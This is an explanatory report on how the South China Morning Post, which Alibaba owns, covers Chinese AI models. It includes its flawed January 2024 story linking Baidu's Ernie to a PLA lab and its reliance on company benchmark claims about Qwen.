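# How the South China Morning Post reports on AI models from Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent

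## What is the South China Morning Post, and which AI models does it cover?

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) is a daily newspaper and Hong Kong's English-language newspaper of record. Tse Tsan-tai, a Chinese writer and campaigner, and Alfred Cunningham, a British journalist, founded it in 1903, when Hong Kong was a British colony. Alibaba now owns it. The SCMP reports heavily on mainland China, and its technology pages now regularly carry stories about Chinese artificial intelligence. These stories often cover Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, four large companies that build their own AI models and compete with one another for users.

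### Owners from 1903 to 2016

The South China Morning Post published its first edition on 6 November 1903 and made its first profit, HK$11,338.90, ten years later, according to *Our Company*, a history on its website. Much later, a thick section of job advertisements made the paper very profitable. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp took control in 1986 and sold its controlling stake in 1993 to the Kerry Group of Robert Kuok, a Malaysian businessman who had made a fortune in sugar.

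Before Alibaba bought the South China Morning Post, the paper's net profit had fallen for four years in a row, to HK$137 million on revenue of HK$1.2 billion, as the Associated Press (2015) reported in *Alibaba buys Hong Kong's South China Morning Post newspaper*. Alibaba announced the purchase on 11 December 2015 without giving a price. Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised Alibaba, puts the price at about HK$2.06 billion, or roughly US$266 million. The seller's shareholders approved the deal on 14 March 2016 and it closed on 5 April, so some accounts date Alibaba's ownership from 2015 and others from 2016.

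Joe Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, explained in a letter to readers why the company was buying the South China Morning Post. Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, printed the letter in *Alibaba to Buy Hong Kong’s South China Morning Post*. Tsai wrote that English-speaking readers from New York to London wanted to understand China and that Alibaba knew how to reach them on their phones. He also promised that editors would make the editorial decisions. Jiemian, a Chinese news site, saw a more competitive motive. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2015), it said that Baidu and Tencent already had their own web news portals and that Alibaba, a latecomer, had made a wise move by buying an influential English title. This was more than seven years before any of these companies had a chatbot.

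### Reports of a sale in 2021

In March 2021, it seemed that the paper might change hands again. Fox Business's *Beijing asks Alibaba to shed its media assets* carried a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government had asked Alibaba to dispose of media holdings. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials were appalled by the length of a list of what the company owned. Alibaba's stakes in listed media companies alone were worth more than $8 billion, including about $3.5 billion in Weibo, a Twitter-like social network. SCMP was a small holding by comparison, and the Journal's sources said the government had not specified which assets Alibaba had to give up. A Bloomberg report of 16 March, on BNN Bloomberg (2021), did name SCMP, citing one person familiar with the matter.

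Weibo seems to have alarmed officials more than the newspaper did. In 2020, scores of Weibo posts about a senior Alibaba executive's alleged affair disappeared, and China's internet regulator concluded that Alibaba was responsible. Officials believed that the Communist Party, not private companies, should shape public opinion.

SCMP's chief executive, Gary Liu, wrote to staff the morning after the first reports. The Standard, another Hong Kong daily, quoted his memo as saying that "Alibaba's commitment to SCMP remains unchanged". It also quoted a second message, in which Liu said there were no plans for an ownership change. Some staff were still worried because the most likely buyer was Chinese, and perhaps state-owned.

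That worry returned in November. Bloomberg, in *Chinese State Firm Weighs Bid to Take Over SCMP From Alibaba*, reported that Bauhinia Culture, a company owned by the Chinese government's main office in Hong Kong, was working on an offer. Alibaba and the newspaper both denied it. According to a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News, Tsai, by then SCMP's chairman, told staff through Liu that there had never been any discussion about SCMP's ownership.

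Tsai's "never" is hard to reconcile with the March reports, unless Beijing's request was general and did not mention SCMP. The accounts come from anonymous sources and interested parties, so there is no way to settle what officials asked for. Alibaba apparently still owned the paper in June 2026, when a topic page on its website, the South China Morning Post's *Qwen*, described Alibaba as "owner of the South China Morning Post". That description is unlikely to be years old, because the page introduces Qwen as a consumer app, which Alibaba launched only in November 2025, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

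### Terms that come up in the coverage

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is a product that uses a language model to answer questions users type.

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In SCMP's *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Feng (2026) described them more loosely as a measure of complexity, with higher figures generally indicating stronger models. That is a fair rule of thumb, but it has many exceptions, including one in the same article. Alibaba ranked its new model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, second only to the American model Claude Fable 5. If that is right, it is stronger than Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had unveiled three days earlier.

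A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which developers score models. Results can differ a good deal from one benchmark to the next, which gives a company some freedom in choosing what to put in its announcement. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November 2026, is a handy case. Alibaba said the model scored near the top on coding. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, went on to give figures from the company's own charts:

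| Coding benchmark | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

Qwen4-Max is narrowly ahead of Anthropic's model on the first test and well behind both competitors on the second. All these scores come from Alibaba. A company claim is a statement that rests only on a developer's word or its own tests, and such claims make up a large part of AI news, in SCMP and elsewhere.

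An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers send requests to the developer's servers. SCMP usually calls open-weight models "open-source". One of its stories, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Alibaba releases record-setting next-generation Qwen3 model to cut costs by 90%*, explained that the open-source approach makes a model's source code available to other developers. This isn't quite right, because the part that matters is the weights. Developers usually publish some code for running the model but keep back the training data, so outsiders can use and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

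### The four companies

| Company | Main business | Model family | First chatbot | Weights | Relation to SCMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Qwen | Tongyi Qianwen, April 2023 | Open for many models; closed for Qwen4-Max | Owner |
| Baidu | Web search | Ernie | Ernie Bot, 16 March 2023 | Open for some, including Ernie 4.5 (June 2025) | Owner's rival |
| ByteDance | Short video (Douyin, TikTok), news | Doubao | Doubao, August 2023 | Doubao mostly closed; a separate model, Seed-OSS, open since August 2025 | Owner's rival |
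| Tencent | Messaging (WeChat), games | Hunyuan | Hunyuan, September 2023; Yuanbao app, May 2024 | Open for some, including Hunyuan-Large (November 2024) | Owner's rival |

The chatbot dates mark when each company first presented its product, which in the first half of 2023 meant a trial for invited users. Chinese regulators did not clear the first group of chatbots for the general public until the end of August 2023, so two correct articles can give launch dates for Ernie Bot that are five months apart.

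The product names can also be confusing. Qwen, originally called Tongyi Qianwen, has been the name of both a family of models and a consumer app since November 2025. Doubao is likewise both a chatbot and the models behind it, while Tencent's chatbot app, Yuanbao, has a different name from its models. A headline about how many people use Qwen may refer to the app, while one about how many developers have downloaded Qwen refers to the open-weight models, so the two figures are not comparable.

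When Alibaba bought the paper, it was mainly a shopping company, and AI models were not part of the argument about the purchase. They are now close to the centre of its business. Its annual report lists "AI + Cloud" and consumption as its two strategic priorities. AI products made up 30 per cent of the cloud division's revenue from outside customers in the first three months of 2026. In the third quarter, AI-related products brought in 17.92 billion yuan (about $2.67 billion), according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That is ten times what Alibaba paid for SCMP. So when SCMP reports on Qwen, it is covering a product that its owner's investors watch closely. Alibaba's rivals are also releasing models. Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview on 12 November, according to the same article.

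### How the coverage is organised and how it spreads

Most of SCMP's reporting on these models appears in its technology section. Feng's two-minute article on Qwen3.8 is typical of the shorter pieces. Alibaba announced the model on X on a Sunday in July 2026, and the story was online by 9.20 that evening. Feng filed it from Guangdong, the mainland province next to Hong Kong. The article attributes the ranking to Alibaba in both the headline and the text.

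One of the section's subsections, "Tech War", covers the rivalry between the United States and China, but it also includes fairly ordinary business news. For example, *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) reports a discount of up to 80 per cent on Qoder, Alibaba's coding tool. Alibaba called the discount "off-peak" because it ran from 10pm to 8am in Beijing. Shen converted the hours to 10am to 8pm US Eastern Time and concluded that the company was probably after American customers. This was a safe inference, since Alibaba had said much the same to users in the Americas in a post on X. Even so, the conversion gives foreign readers context that a price list would not.

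The technology desk shares this coverage with science reporters on the newspaper's China desk. They follow Chinese research papers, including military research, and some of those papers involve the same companies' models. Technology reporters often start from a company's announcement, and science reporters from an academic article that the company may have had no part in. One of these science stories, about Baidu's Ernie, led to a public dispute in January 2024.

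Topic pages gather stories from across the site under one heading, but they can include stories about rival companies' models. The June 2026 version of the Qwen page, for example, listed an article on whether Chinese users would pay for ByteDance's Doubao. The page also may not list every story about Qwen.

SCMP introduced a paywall in 2002, six years after its website opened. To win readers abroad, Alibaba removed the paywall at 6pm on the day its purchase of the paper closed, according to Alizila's *Alibaba Completes South China Morning Post Acquisition*. The paper began charging again in August 2020, after four years of free access. Visitors can now open a certain number of articles before they have to subscribe. Mainland China blocks the site, so the people it writes about mostly cannot read it without special software.

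Its audience is therefore largely elsewhere. The South China Morning Post's *Corporate Overview* claims a global reach of 35 million and readers in 190 countries. These are the publisher's own figures, and they do not show how many of those people read about AI. The same page counts more than 650 staff, mostly in Hong Kong, with teams in mainland China, Singapore and the United States. This staff is the main attraction for people who follow Chinese AI but don't read Chinese. A few Western news agencies also report on Qwen or Ernie in English, but not many newsrooms have as many people near the companies or will write up a price change on a coding tool.

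SCMP also has its own sources. Its story on Qwen3-Next, a model Alibaba released in September 2025, mentions an earlier SCMP report that Apple had agreed to use Qwen in its iPhone software in mainland China. SCMP attributed that report to people familiar with the matter rather than to a press release.

Many people read this reporting without visiting scmp.com. The Star in Malaysia, for example, republished the Qwen3-Next story, including the sentence saying that Alibaba owns SCMP. Republication lets people read articles without going through the paywall, but they may not know where the articles come from. The Star's copy refers to "the Post's report in February", which leaves Malaysian readers to work out which newspaper "the Post" is.

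## How did SCMP report on Baidu's Ernie, and what went wrong in January 2024?

Baidu was the first of the four companies to present a chatbot, so Ernie Bot was SCMP's first chance to cover a product that would soon compete with its owner's. Baidu launched it in Beijing on 16 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, spoke for about half an hour, showing slides and recordings of the chatbot at work rather than a live demonstration. Only selected users could try Ernie Bot afterwards.

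### The launch of Ernie Bot

SCMP's coverage of Ernie's launch was critical. Feng and Pan (2023) called the lack of a live demonstration "a letdown" in *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*, and the full headline also mentioned dashed hopes and a tumbling share price. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell as much as 10 per cent while Li was on stage and closed 6.4 per cent down. The disappointment was newsworthy because the shares had risen 15 per cent in February on the news that Baidu was working on a rival to ChatGPT.

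Fortune, an American business magazine with no tie to Alibaba, was at least as harsh. Taylor (2023) wrote in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut* that the shares "nose-dived" and put the loss at around $3 billion. Taylor also repeated a fund manager's complaint to Bloomberg that "so far it's all just PowerPoints", but ended the article with analysts who still had hopes for Baidu.

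Two outlets that specialise in China were milder. TechNode, a technology news site, also reported the recordings but gave more room to Baidu's side, including its claim that 30,000 businesses had applied within an hour to test the enterprise version. TechNode's reporter described the share price as "dipping slightly" in one paragraph and falling 6.36 per cent in another. Caixin's *Baidu Launches Challenger to ChatGPT in Global AI Race* (2023) had a neutral headline and opened with the product and its release plans.

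So SCMP was harsher than Caixin and TechNode and about as harsh as Fortune. But its reporters, Feng and Pan, also softened the criticism by pointing out that the wider market was falling that day and that Google had used a recorded demonstration for its own chatbot, Bard, a month earlier. Reporters who wanted to embarrass Baidu would probably have left both points out.

Reviews were kinder once people outside Baidu had used the chatbot. About three weeks after the launch, The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China’s answer to ChatGPT?* described users' reaction as broadly positive. One tester on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, thought Ernie was better than GPT-3.5 at maths but gave it 65 out of 100 overall, compared with 90 for GPT-4. This is consistent with SCMP's report, since Feng and Pan were writing about an event where the audience couldn't type questions into Ernie Bot,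 and The China Project also called the launch a disappointment.

### "Forged a physical link"

Ten months later, on Friday 12 January 2024, SCMP published a story that did Baidu much more damage, *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*. SCMP reported that a laboratory at a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese military, had "forged a physical link" between its own AI system and two commercial models, Ernie and Spark, the latter from the Chinese company iFlyTek. The story was based on a single paper in *Command Control & Simulation*, a Chinese journal that belongs to a research institute of a state-owned shipbuilder.

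A physical link would have been serious for Baidu because someone there would presumably have had to help set it up. Investors feared American sanctions like those on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

Baidu's American shares fell 7 per cent that Friday. On Saturday, Baidu told SCMP that it had no partnership with the university and that the researchers, if they had used its model at all, would have used the public version. SCMP added the denial to its article. *Baidu's ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot Is Not Linked to Chinese Army* (Xu, 2024) reported that the Hong Kong shares closed 11.5 per cent down at HK$100.50 on Monday. The fall was their worst in a day since 2022 and cut Baidu's value by about HK$36 billion. Steven Leung of the brokerage UOB Kay Hian told Bloomberg that "investors sell first no matter if the news is true or not" because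 relations between the two countries were so tense (published in Daily Maverick as *Baidu denies report of military ties after shares plummet*).

People outside mainland China had trouble checking the claim. According to a later Bloomberg report, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Baidu Sinks Most Since 2022 Despite Denying Links to PLA AI*, the link to the journal paper worked on the mainland but led to an error page in Hong Kong and Taiwan. By then SCMP had replaced "physical link" with a statement that the laboratory had "tested its AI system on" the two models, a change Bloomberg said the newspaper made "without explanation".

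Baidu responded that evening with a stock exchange filing, *Response to Media Reports* (2024). The company stated that Ernie Bot was open to the general public and that the researchers had prompted it "using the functions available to any user interacting with generative AI tools". Baidu said it had not collaborated with the researchers or their institutions, or given them any tailored service. It also noted that SCMP had "clarified and corrected" its report.

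The shares recovered a little on Tuesday, rising by as much as 4.3 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Baidu Recoups Some Losses After Denying Report on PLA AI Links* (2024). Analysts at Citigroup thought investors might have overreacted. Vey-Sern Ling, of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée, doubted that the shares would recover immediately, because the story had left investors wondering about Baidu's geopolitical risks.

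### What the researchers did with Ernie

The most detailed criticism of the story is *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, published in Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter about China founded and edited by Zichen Wang. Wang spent 11 years at Xinhua, China's state news agency, and has worked since October 2022 at the Center for China and Globalization, a non-governmental think tank in Beijing, according to *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals* from CSIS, an American think tank. Yuxuan Jia, a colleague and associate editor of The East is Read, another of the center's newsletters, wrote the final part of the critique, on the quality of the journal paper.

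Someone with Wang's career may be quicker than most to defend a Chinese company against an unflattering story. But Wang printed the Chinese passages next to English translations, so anyone who reads Chinese can check the argument. Wang also declared no trades in Baidu's shares.

Wang's main objection is that SCMP presented a proposal as a working machine. The journal's abstract supports this. *Research on situation awareness agent based on large models* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for a program that would take in battlefield information and predict what happens next. The researchers designed parts for memory, planning, execution and evaluation, and discussed how language models might serve as the memory. The abstract has no results from a finished system. In the conclusion, which Wang translated, the researchers called their work "a preliminary idea and attempt".

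They did report experiments with Ernie and Spark, but these came to three prompts:

- The researchers gave Ernie a list of Libyan and American forces and the American targets, told it to assume an attack in two phases, and asked for the reconnaissance route in the opening phase. Ernie replied by dividing up the aircraft.
- They asked Ernie how Libya should respond if it learned of the American plan. Ernie suggested, among other things, concentrating missile brigades around Tripoli and Benghazi.
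- They gave Spark a map from the 1991 Gulf War and asked where several of the forces on it would go next.

SCMP reported that the models had "successfully predicted the next move of the US military", but in the passages that Jia quotes, the researchers complained that Ernie's answers were too general. SCMP did report that complaint. The researchers thought the map had made Spark's answers more specific. Jia also found a flaw in the test: the events were decades old, so Ernie's training text may well have included accounts of them. The prompt had also already divided the attack into two phases, so that part of Ernie's answer came from the prompt.

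### What SCMP corrected and what it left standing

According to Pekingnology, SCMP did not mark the change on the page until 6:04 pm on Monday, about two hours after the Hong Kong market had closed. This fits with Bloomberg, which noticed an unexplained edit, and with *Baidu denies Chinese military link after report sent stock tumbling* (Goldstein, 2024), which described a proper correction at about 8.30 pm Hong Kong time. The edit was probably made earlier in the day or over the weekend, because Bloomberg's first version, published before the day's losses reached 11.5 per cent, already used the new wording, "tested". If so, SCMP withdrew its most alarming claim without telling readers, while investors were still selling.

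The correction covered one phrase. Several other claims were still in the article in June 2026, and they don't match the journal paper as Wang and Jia translate it:

| SCMP's claim | What the researchers did or wrote | In June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory "forged a physical link" to Ernie and Spark | They typed prompts into the models | Corrected to "tested" |
| Headline: military AI "connects" to commercial models | They described no connection | Unchanged |
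| The process is "completely free of human involvement" | People wrote the prompts | Unchanged |
| They simulated a US invasion of Libya in 2011 | They used the American attack of 1986 | Unchanged |
| The military AI created a detailed map for Spark | They made an image of an existing map of a well-known battle | Unchanged |
| Sun called the published work "the tip of the iceberg" | Wang could not find this in the paper | Unchanged |

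Even the claim of a link partly remains in the South China Morning Post article. One sentence still says the researchers gave no details "of the link between the two systems", although a line under the headline gives Baidu's view that there is no direct link.

Goldstein repeated the wrong date, 2011, attributing it to SCMP, and so did Global Times' *Baidu strongly denies rumor of link* (2024), which attacked the coverage. The weapons and targets should have revealed the error. The researchers' list included F-111F bombers, which the US Air Force retired in the 1990s, and Muammar Gaddafi's residence was among the targets, as it was in the American air strikes of 15 April 1986.

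The critique also contains minor errors. Jia misidentified the Libyan case as Operation Prairie Fire, a naval clash in the Gulf of Sidra about three weeks before the air strikes, and Wang called the Gulf War operation "Sandstorm" instead of Desert Storm. Wang's complaint about translation is also weaker than it looks. SCMP's "completely free of human involvement" comes from the Chinese term *quan zidong*, which ordinarily means "fully automatic", so the translation was close. SCMP's mistake was to treat a description of the method the researchers hoped to develop as a description of what they had done. The researchers' own wording added to the confusion, since one sentence has "an agent" describing the battlefield, as if the program already existed.

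Wang's statement that there was no "military AI" also goes further than the evidence. Jia lists earlier papers by the same team on programs that play war games, so the laboratory may well have had AI systems of some kind, but the journal paper doesn't describe any of them exchanging information with Ernie.

SCMP withdrew only its claim of a physical link and stood by the rest of its report, though the phrase "clarified and corrected" in Baidu's filing sounds close to a retraction. The filing also listed GPT-4 and other foreign models that the journal paper mentions alongside Ernie. *Baidu strongly refutes rumor surrounding Ernie bot in recent reports* (Meng, 2024), an article in the state-owned China Daily, took this to mean that the researchers had used those models as well. According to Wang, they tried their prompts only on Ernie and Spark. The foreign models probably come from a table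 in which the researchers listed other people's agent programs and the models behind them.

### Alibaba's interest in the story

Alibaba's ownership of SCMP was relevant because Alibaba was competing with Baidu in AI by this time, but few of the follow-up reports mentioned it. MediaPost's *Baidu AI Linked To China's PLA* did, while Bloomberg named Alibaba on the Tuesday only as another company in the AI race.

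It is harder to say whether SCMP told its own readers. The article has no disclosure line from Baidu's denial onwards, and neither do the two early paragraphs that Wang quotes. But SCMP could have put one elsewhere near the top, where the article first mentions Baidu.

The harm to Baidu, a rival of the SCMP's owner, Alibaba, does not show that anyone intended it. The story also named iFlyTek, and a more ordinary explanation for most of the mistakes is that a reporter made a thin and confusing paper sound like a breakthrough. The wrong date for the Libyan attack did not harm Baidu. Alibaba is also a Chinese AI company, so it would not obviously gain from a scare about American sanctions on such companies. Wang and the two state outlets did not accuse Alibaba of involvement in the story. Global Times quoted a commentator who blamed "Western media", although the SCMP is a Hong Kong newspaper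 with a Chinese owner.

The late correction notice is more troubling, because by Monday SCMP knew that the claim was wrong and that Baidu disputed any partnership. But newspapers with no stake in a story also change articles without saying so and explain the changes late.

### After the early lead

SCMP and Baidu had at least one more quarrel. In May 2024, Baidu's head of public relations, Qu Jing, was already in trouble over videos on Douyin, including one telling PR staff to keep their phones on 24 hours a day. Social media users then found a video of Qu whipping a doll labeled "SCMP", according to Gordon (2024), *Baidu’s PR chief apologizes after her social media post*. The Financial Times attributed this to anger over a negative SCMP article. Gordon did not identify the article, and there is no good reason to assume it was the military one.

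Baidu's bigger problem was competition. By Baidu's count, Ernie Bot had more than 100 million users in December 2023, 200 million in April 2024 and 430 million that November. These look like running totals of everyone who had ever signed up, which would not fall when people left for other chatbots. Fortune (2025) wrote on 12 February 2025 that Baidu, despite its head start, now faced an array of Chinese rivals. The next day Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would become free. Baidu credited lower running costs, but Fortune pointed to a price war that had intensified in January, when ByteDance and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released cheap new models.

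The same month, SCMP reported on Apple's agreement to use Qwen, less than two years after Baidu had released a chatbot ahead of Alibaba.

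## How does SCMP report on Qwen, Doubao and Hunyuan?

Much AI news consists of company claims, so the value of a report depends largely on what the reporter adds. Readers can judge this by checking who makes the claim, whether anyone outside the company has tested it, whether the reporter quotes a critic or a rival, and whether the headline makes clear whose claim it is.

The table covers the headlines and opening paragraphs of seven SCMP stories about Qwen. Seven stories are too few to show how often SCMP checks what Alibaba tells it.

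| Story | Who makes the main claim | Outside test or data | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Qianwen, April 2023 | Nobody; no claim about performance | None | Nothing to attribute |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, November 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen team | None | Claim given as fact |
| QwQ-32B, March 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen team | None | Partly attributed |
| Qwen3, April 2025 | An outside analyst | Opinion, no test | Attributed to analysts |
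| Qwen3 on more platforms, May 2025 | LiveBench and Hugging Face | Two rankings | No claim about performance |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | Alibaba executives | None | No claim about performance |
| Qwen3.8 preview, July 2026 | Alibaba, on X | None | Attributed to Alibaba |

None of the seven openings quotes a critic or a competitor. The analyst in April 2025 comes closest, and he was complimentary.

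### A quiet start in 2023

Alibaba put Tongyi Qianwen online on 7 April 2023, three weeks after Baidu presented Ernie Bot. It announced the chatbot on WeChat and let only invited corporate customers try it. In *Alibaba unveils ChatGPT alternative Tongyi Qianwen under cloud services*, Jiang called the website "sparse" and noted that it had no details of what the chatbot could do. Alibaba, which owns SCMP, did not immediately respond to the paper's request for comment. For background, Jiang used the chatbot's terms of use and a slide deck about AliceMind, a language model that Alibaba's research institute had presented the previous September.

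SCMP had been harsher about the launch of Ernie Bot, but expectations were higher for that launch because Baidu's founder appeared on stage in front of hopeful investors, while Alibaba put up a web page. By April, SCMP had softened its view of Ernie Bot and wrote of a "mixed reception", which fits the kinder reviews that users had given since the launch.

Alibaba gave a proper demonstration the following Tuesday. *Alibaba shows off its generative AI technology* (Horwitz and Ye, 2023), a Reuters report, says that Tongyi Qianwen had drafted invitation letters and that Alibaba would soon build it into all its apps. The report is warmer than Jiang's, but Jiang had no such demonstration to describe.

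When Alibaba opened the chatbot to the public that September, SCMP named Alibaba's rivals in the headline of *Alibaba opens AI model Tongyi Qianwen to public*, which continued "in competition with Baidu, Tencent and other Chinese Big Tech firms". The article also listed Ernie Bot among the other approved services.

### Company scores and outside rankings

The coverage became more enthusiastic once Alibaba had benchmark scores to announce. In November 2024, Jiang reported in *Alibaba’s new AI model rivals OpenAI’s GPT-4o in coding ability* that Qwen2.5 Coder had beaten GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine of 12 evaluations. A line under the headline credits this to "a statement", and the text names the Qwen team. The headline has no attribution, so someone who read only the headline would take the claim as established.

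The evaluations included public coding tests such as HumanEval, and the model was open-weight, so outsiders could have repeated them. Jiang had less support for calling the result a sign that Chinese companies were neck-and-neck with American ones "in open source models", because neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet is open.

In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model designed to reason through complex problems. In the text of *'Better than DeepSeek and OpenAI'*, Jiang attributed the performance claims to the Qwen team's blog, which said the model matched or outperformed DeepSeek's R1 in mathematics, coding and general problem-solving with 32 billion parameters against R1's 671 billion. The rest of the headline, "Alibaba touts open-source AI model that beats rivals", was less careful, because it presents the model's superiority as a fact rather than as Alibaba's claim.

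The size comparison also overstates QwQ-32B's efficiency advantage. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token, or piece of text, so the difference in computing work is much smaller than 671 to 32.

Jiang reported that Alibaba's shares rose nearly 8.4 per cent that day, to HK$140.80. This figure came from outside Alibaba, but it reflects investors' reaction to the news, not the model's quality. For further support, Jiang cited a recent SCMP column by Joe Tsai, by then Alibaba's chairman, on the importance of practical applications. The two sources who favoured the model's design, the Qwen team and Tsai, were therefore both from Alibaba.

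Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models, at the end of April 2025. In *Alibaba’s Qwen3 AI model family helps narrow tech gap*, SCMP's Jiang this time quoted an outsider, Su Lian Jye of the research firm Omdia, who thought Chinese companies had significantly closed the gap with American ones. Su also thought American restrictions on chip exports mattered less than before because Huawei and Cambricon could supply alternatives. This independent opinion about the industry is useful, but it is not a test of Qwen3. Bloomberg's story, in the version published by Fortune (Ding, 2025), was headlined *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, which makes no claim about whether the gap had narrowed.

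The same SCMP article called Qwen "the world's largest open-source AI ecosystem", ahead of Meta's Llama, without giving a source. Figures published more than a year later make this plausible. Rai (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million.

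The size of that lead is uncertain, because the 3 billion comes from Alibaba and the other two figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The figures also cover different periods, and the companies may not have counted the same sites. Alibaba has also released more than 460 models, and one developer can download several of them, or the same one many times. Still, Hugging Face's own report described Qwen as "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem", so Alibaba is not alone in thinking it is far ahead. Bloomberg's headline gave Alibaba's figure as fact, as SCMP's did for Qwen2.5 Coder. Unattributed headlines are common in technology news and are weak evidence of favouritism by themselves.

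The best-supported of the seven stories is Jiang's *Alibaba pushes global adoption of Qwen3 AI models*, which cites two results that did not come from Alibaba. The article was mainly about which software could now run Qwen3. Further down, it reported that Qwen3 had overtaken R1 as the highest-ranked open model on LiveBench, an independent site that tests language models on coding, maths, data analysis and following instructions. It also cited a February ranking from Hugging Face in which the top ten open models were all built on Qwen.

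By September 2025, SCMP was again relying on company figures in its coverage of Qwen3-Next. The headline on The Star's copy of the article, about a "record-setting" model that would "cut costs by 90%", has no attribution. In the text, the 90% figure is the Qwen team's estimate of how much less the new model cost to train than Qwen3-32B, one of its earlier models. A customer could easily have read the headline as a promise about prices.

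Shen's *Alibaba unveils new Qwen model, custom chips* relied on what the company said when it presented Qwen3.7-Max at its cloud conference in Hangzhou in May 2026. Zhou Jingren, an Alibaba executive, claimed the model outperformed every other Chinese model. Alibaba also said the model could work on its own for up to 35 hours without getting worse.

Outside evidence supports Zhou's claim better than the 35-hour figure. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model scored highest among Chinese models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The 35-hour figure comes from an internal Alibaba test in which the model worked on improving one piece of code for that long. It made 1,158 calls to software tools, and the resulting code ran about ten times faster than a standard version. The result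 is impressive if it holds up, but nobody outside Alibaba had repeated it.

### Qwen3.8 in SCMP, Reuters and Fortune

Feng's report of 19 July 2026 covered only a preview of Qwen3.8, which Alibaba ranked second to Claude Fable 5. Alibaba released the finished model, Qwen3.8-Max, on 3 August. That day, Reuters covered the release in a report that AsiaOne published as *Alibaba unveils its most capable AI model to date* (2026), and Nusca (2026) covered it for Fortune's technology newsletter in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*.

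| | SCMP's opening, 19 July | Reuters, 3 August | Fortune, 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Second only to Claude Fable 5, says Alibaba | Alibaba's largest and most capable model, says Alibaba | Edges out Kimi K3 on key benchmarks, says Alibaba |
| Outside ranking | None | Arena, for text and for images | None |
| Outside voice | None | None | A bank's data scientist, on how fast Alibaba releases models |
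| Bigger means better? | Generally | Not automatically | No comment |
| Can people download Qwen3.8? | No information | No information | No information |

SCMP reported what Alibaba claimed, where to try the preview and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was larger. But Feng's opening names no test, so readers could not tell what "second" referred to.

Reuters reported that Qwen3.8-Max became the highest-ranked Chinese model for text on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which and vote for the better one. It ranked behind Claude Fable 5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. For images, it was second only to a version of Fable 5. Alibaba (2026) reported the same positions, fifth for text and second for images, in its own announcement.

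On Arena, the July claim was right about images but wrong about text. "Second only to Anthropic" would have been true of both. None of the three articles mentioned this. Feng couldn't have, because the finished model wasn't on Arena until August, and the preview may have performed differently from it. But Feng could have told readers which tests Alibaba had in mind, or that it hadn't named any. SCMP does report Arena rankings. Shen's June article on Qwen discounts links to an earlier SCMP story about Qwen previews being the highest-ranking Chinese models on the site.

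Reuters also made a mistake when it reported that Alibaba would release Qwen3.8-Max through its cloud platform the following week. According to Alibaba, developers could already use the model there, and the company would publish the weights the following week. Reuters explained what open-weight models are and said that Chinese companies tend to make them, but did not report that Qwen3.8-Max was about to become one.

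Fortune's readers learned the least about how good the model was. Nusca attributed the claim of beating Kimi K3 to Alibaba but didn't name the benchmarks or give any scores. Independent results were mixed, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a later article from DeepLearning.AI:

- On the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 and Kimi K3 scored 60.
- On GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional work, only two Claude models beat Qwen3.8-Max.
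- On Arena's web development ranking, Kimi K3 was slightly ahead, with 1,675 points to 1,667.

Qwen3.8-Max also cost more to use than its low prices suggested. It produced more text than its competitors to finish a job, so each Intelligence Index task cost $1.13, compared with $0.86 for Kimi K3.

### How open is Qwen?

SCMP has often praised Alibaba for openness. In SCMP's two Qwen3 stories from 2025, Jiang wrote of the company's "leadership position in the global open-source community". Qwen3 earned that description, but Alibaba already had another line of models, called Max, which it had started in January 2025 and offered only through its own services. Neither story mentions this in its opening.

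Alibaba's closed models became more important. In 2025 it released Qwen3-Max, its biggest language model until then, with closed weights. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, also from DeepLearning.AI, contrasted it with the open Qwen3 models released alongside it. From late 2025, all the top Qwen models were closed, while smaller ones stayed open. DeepLearning.AI suspected that Alibaba wanted to earn money from its best models rather than spread them as widely as possible.

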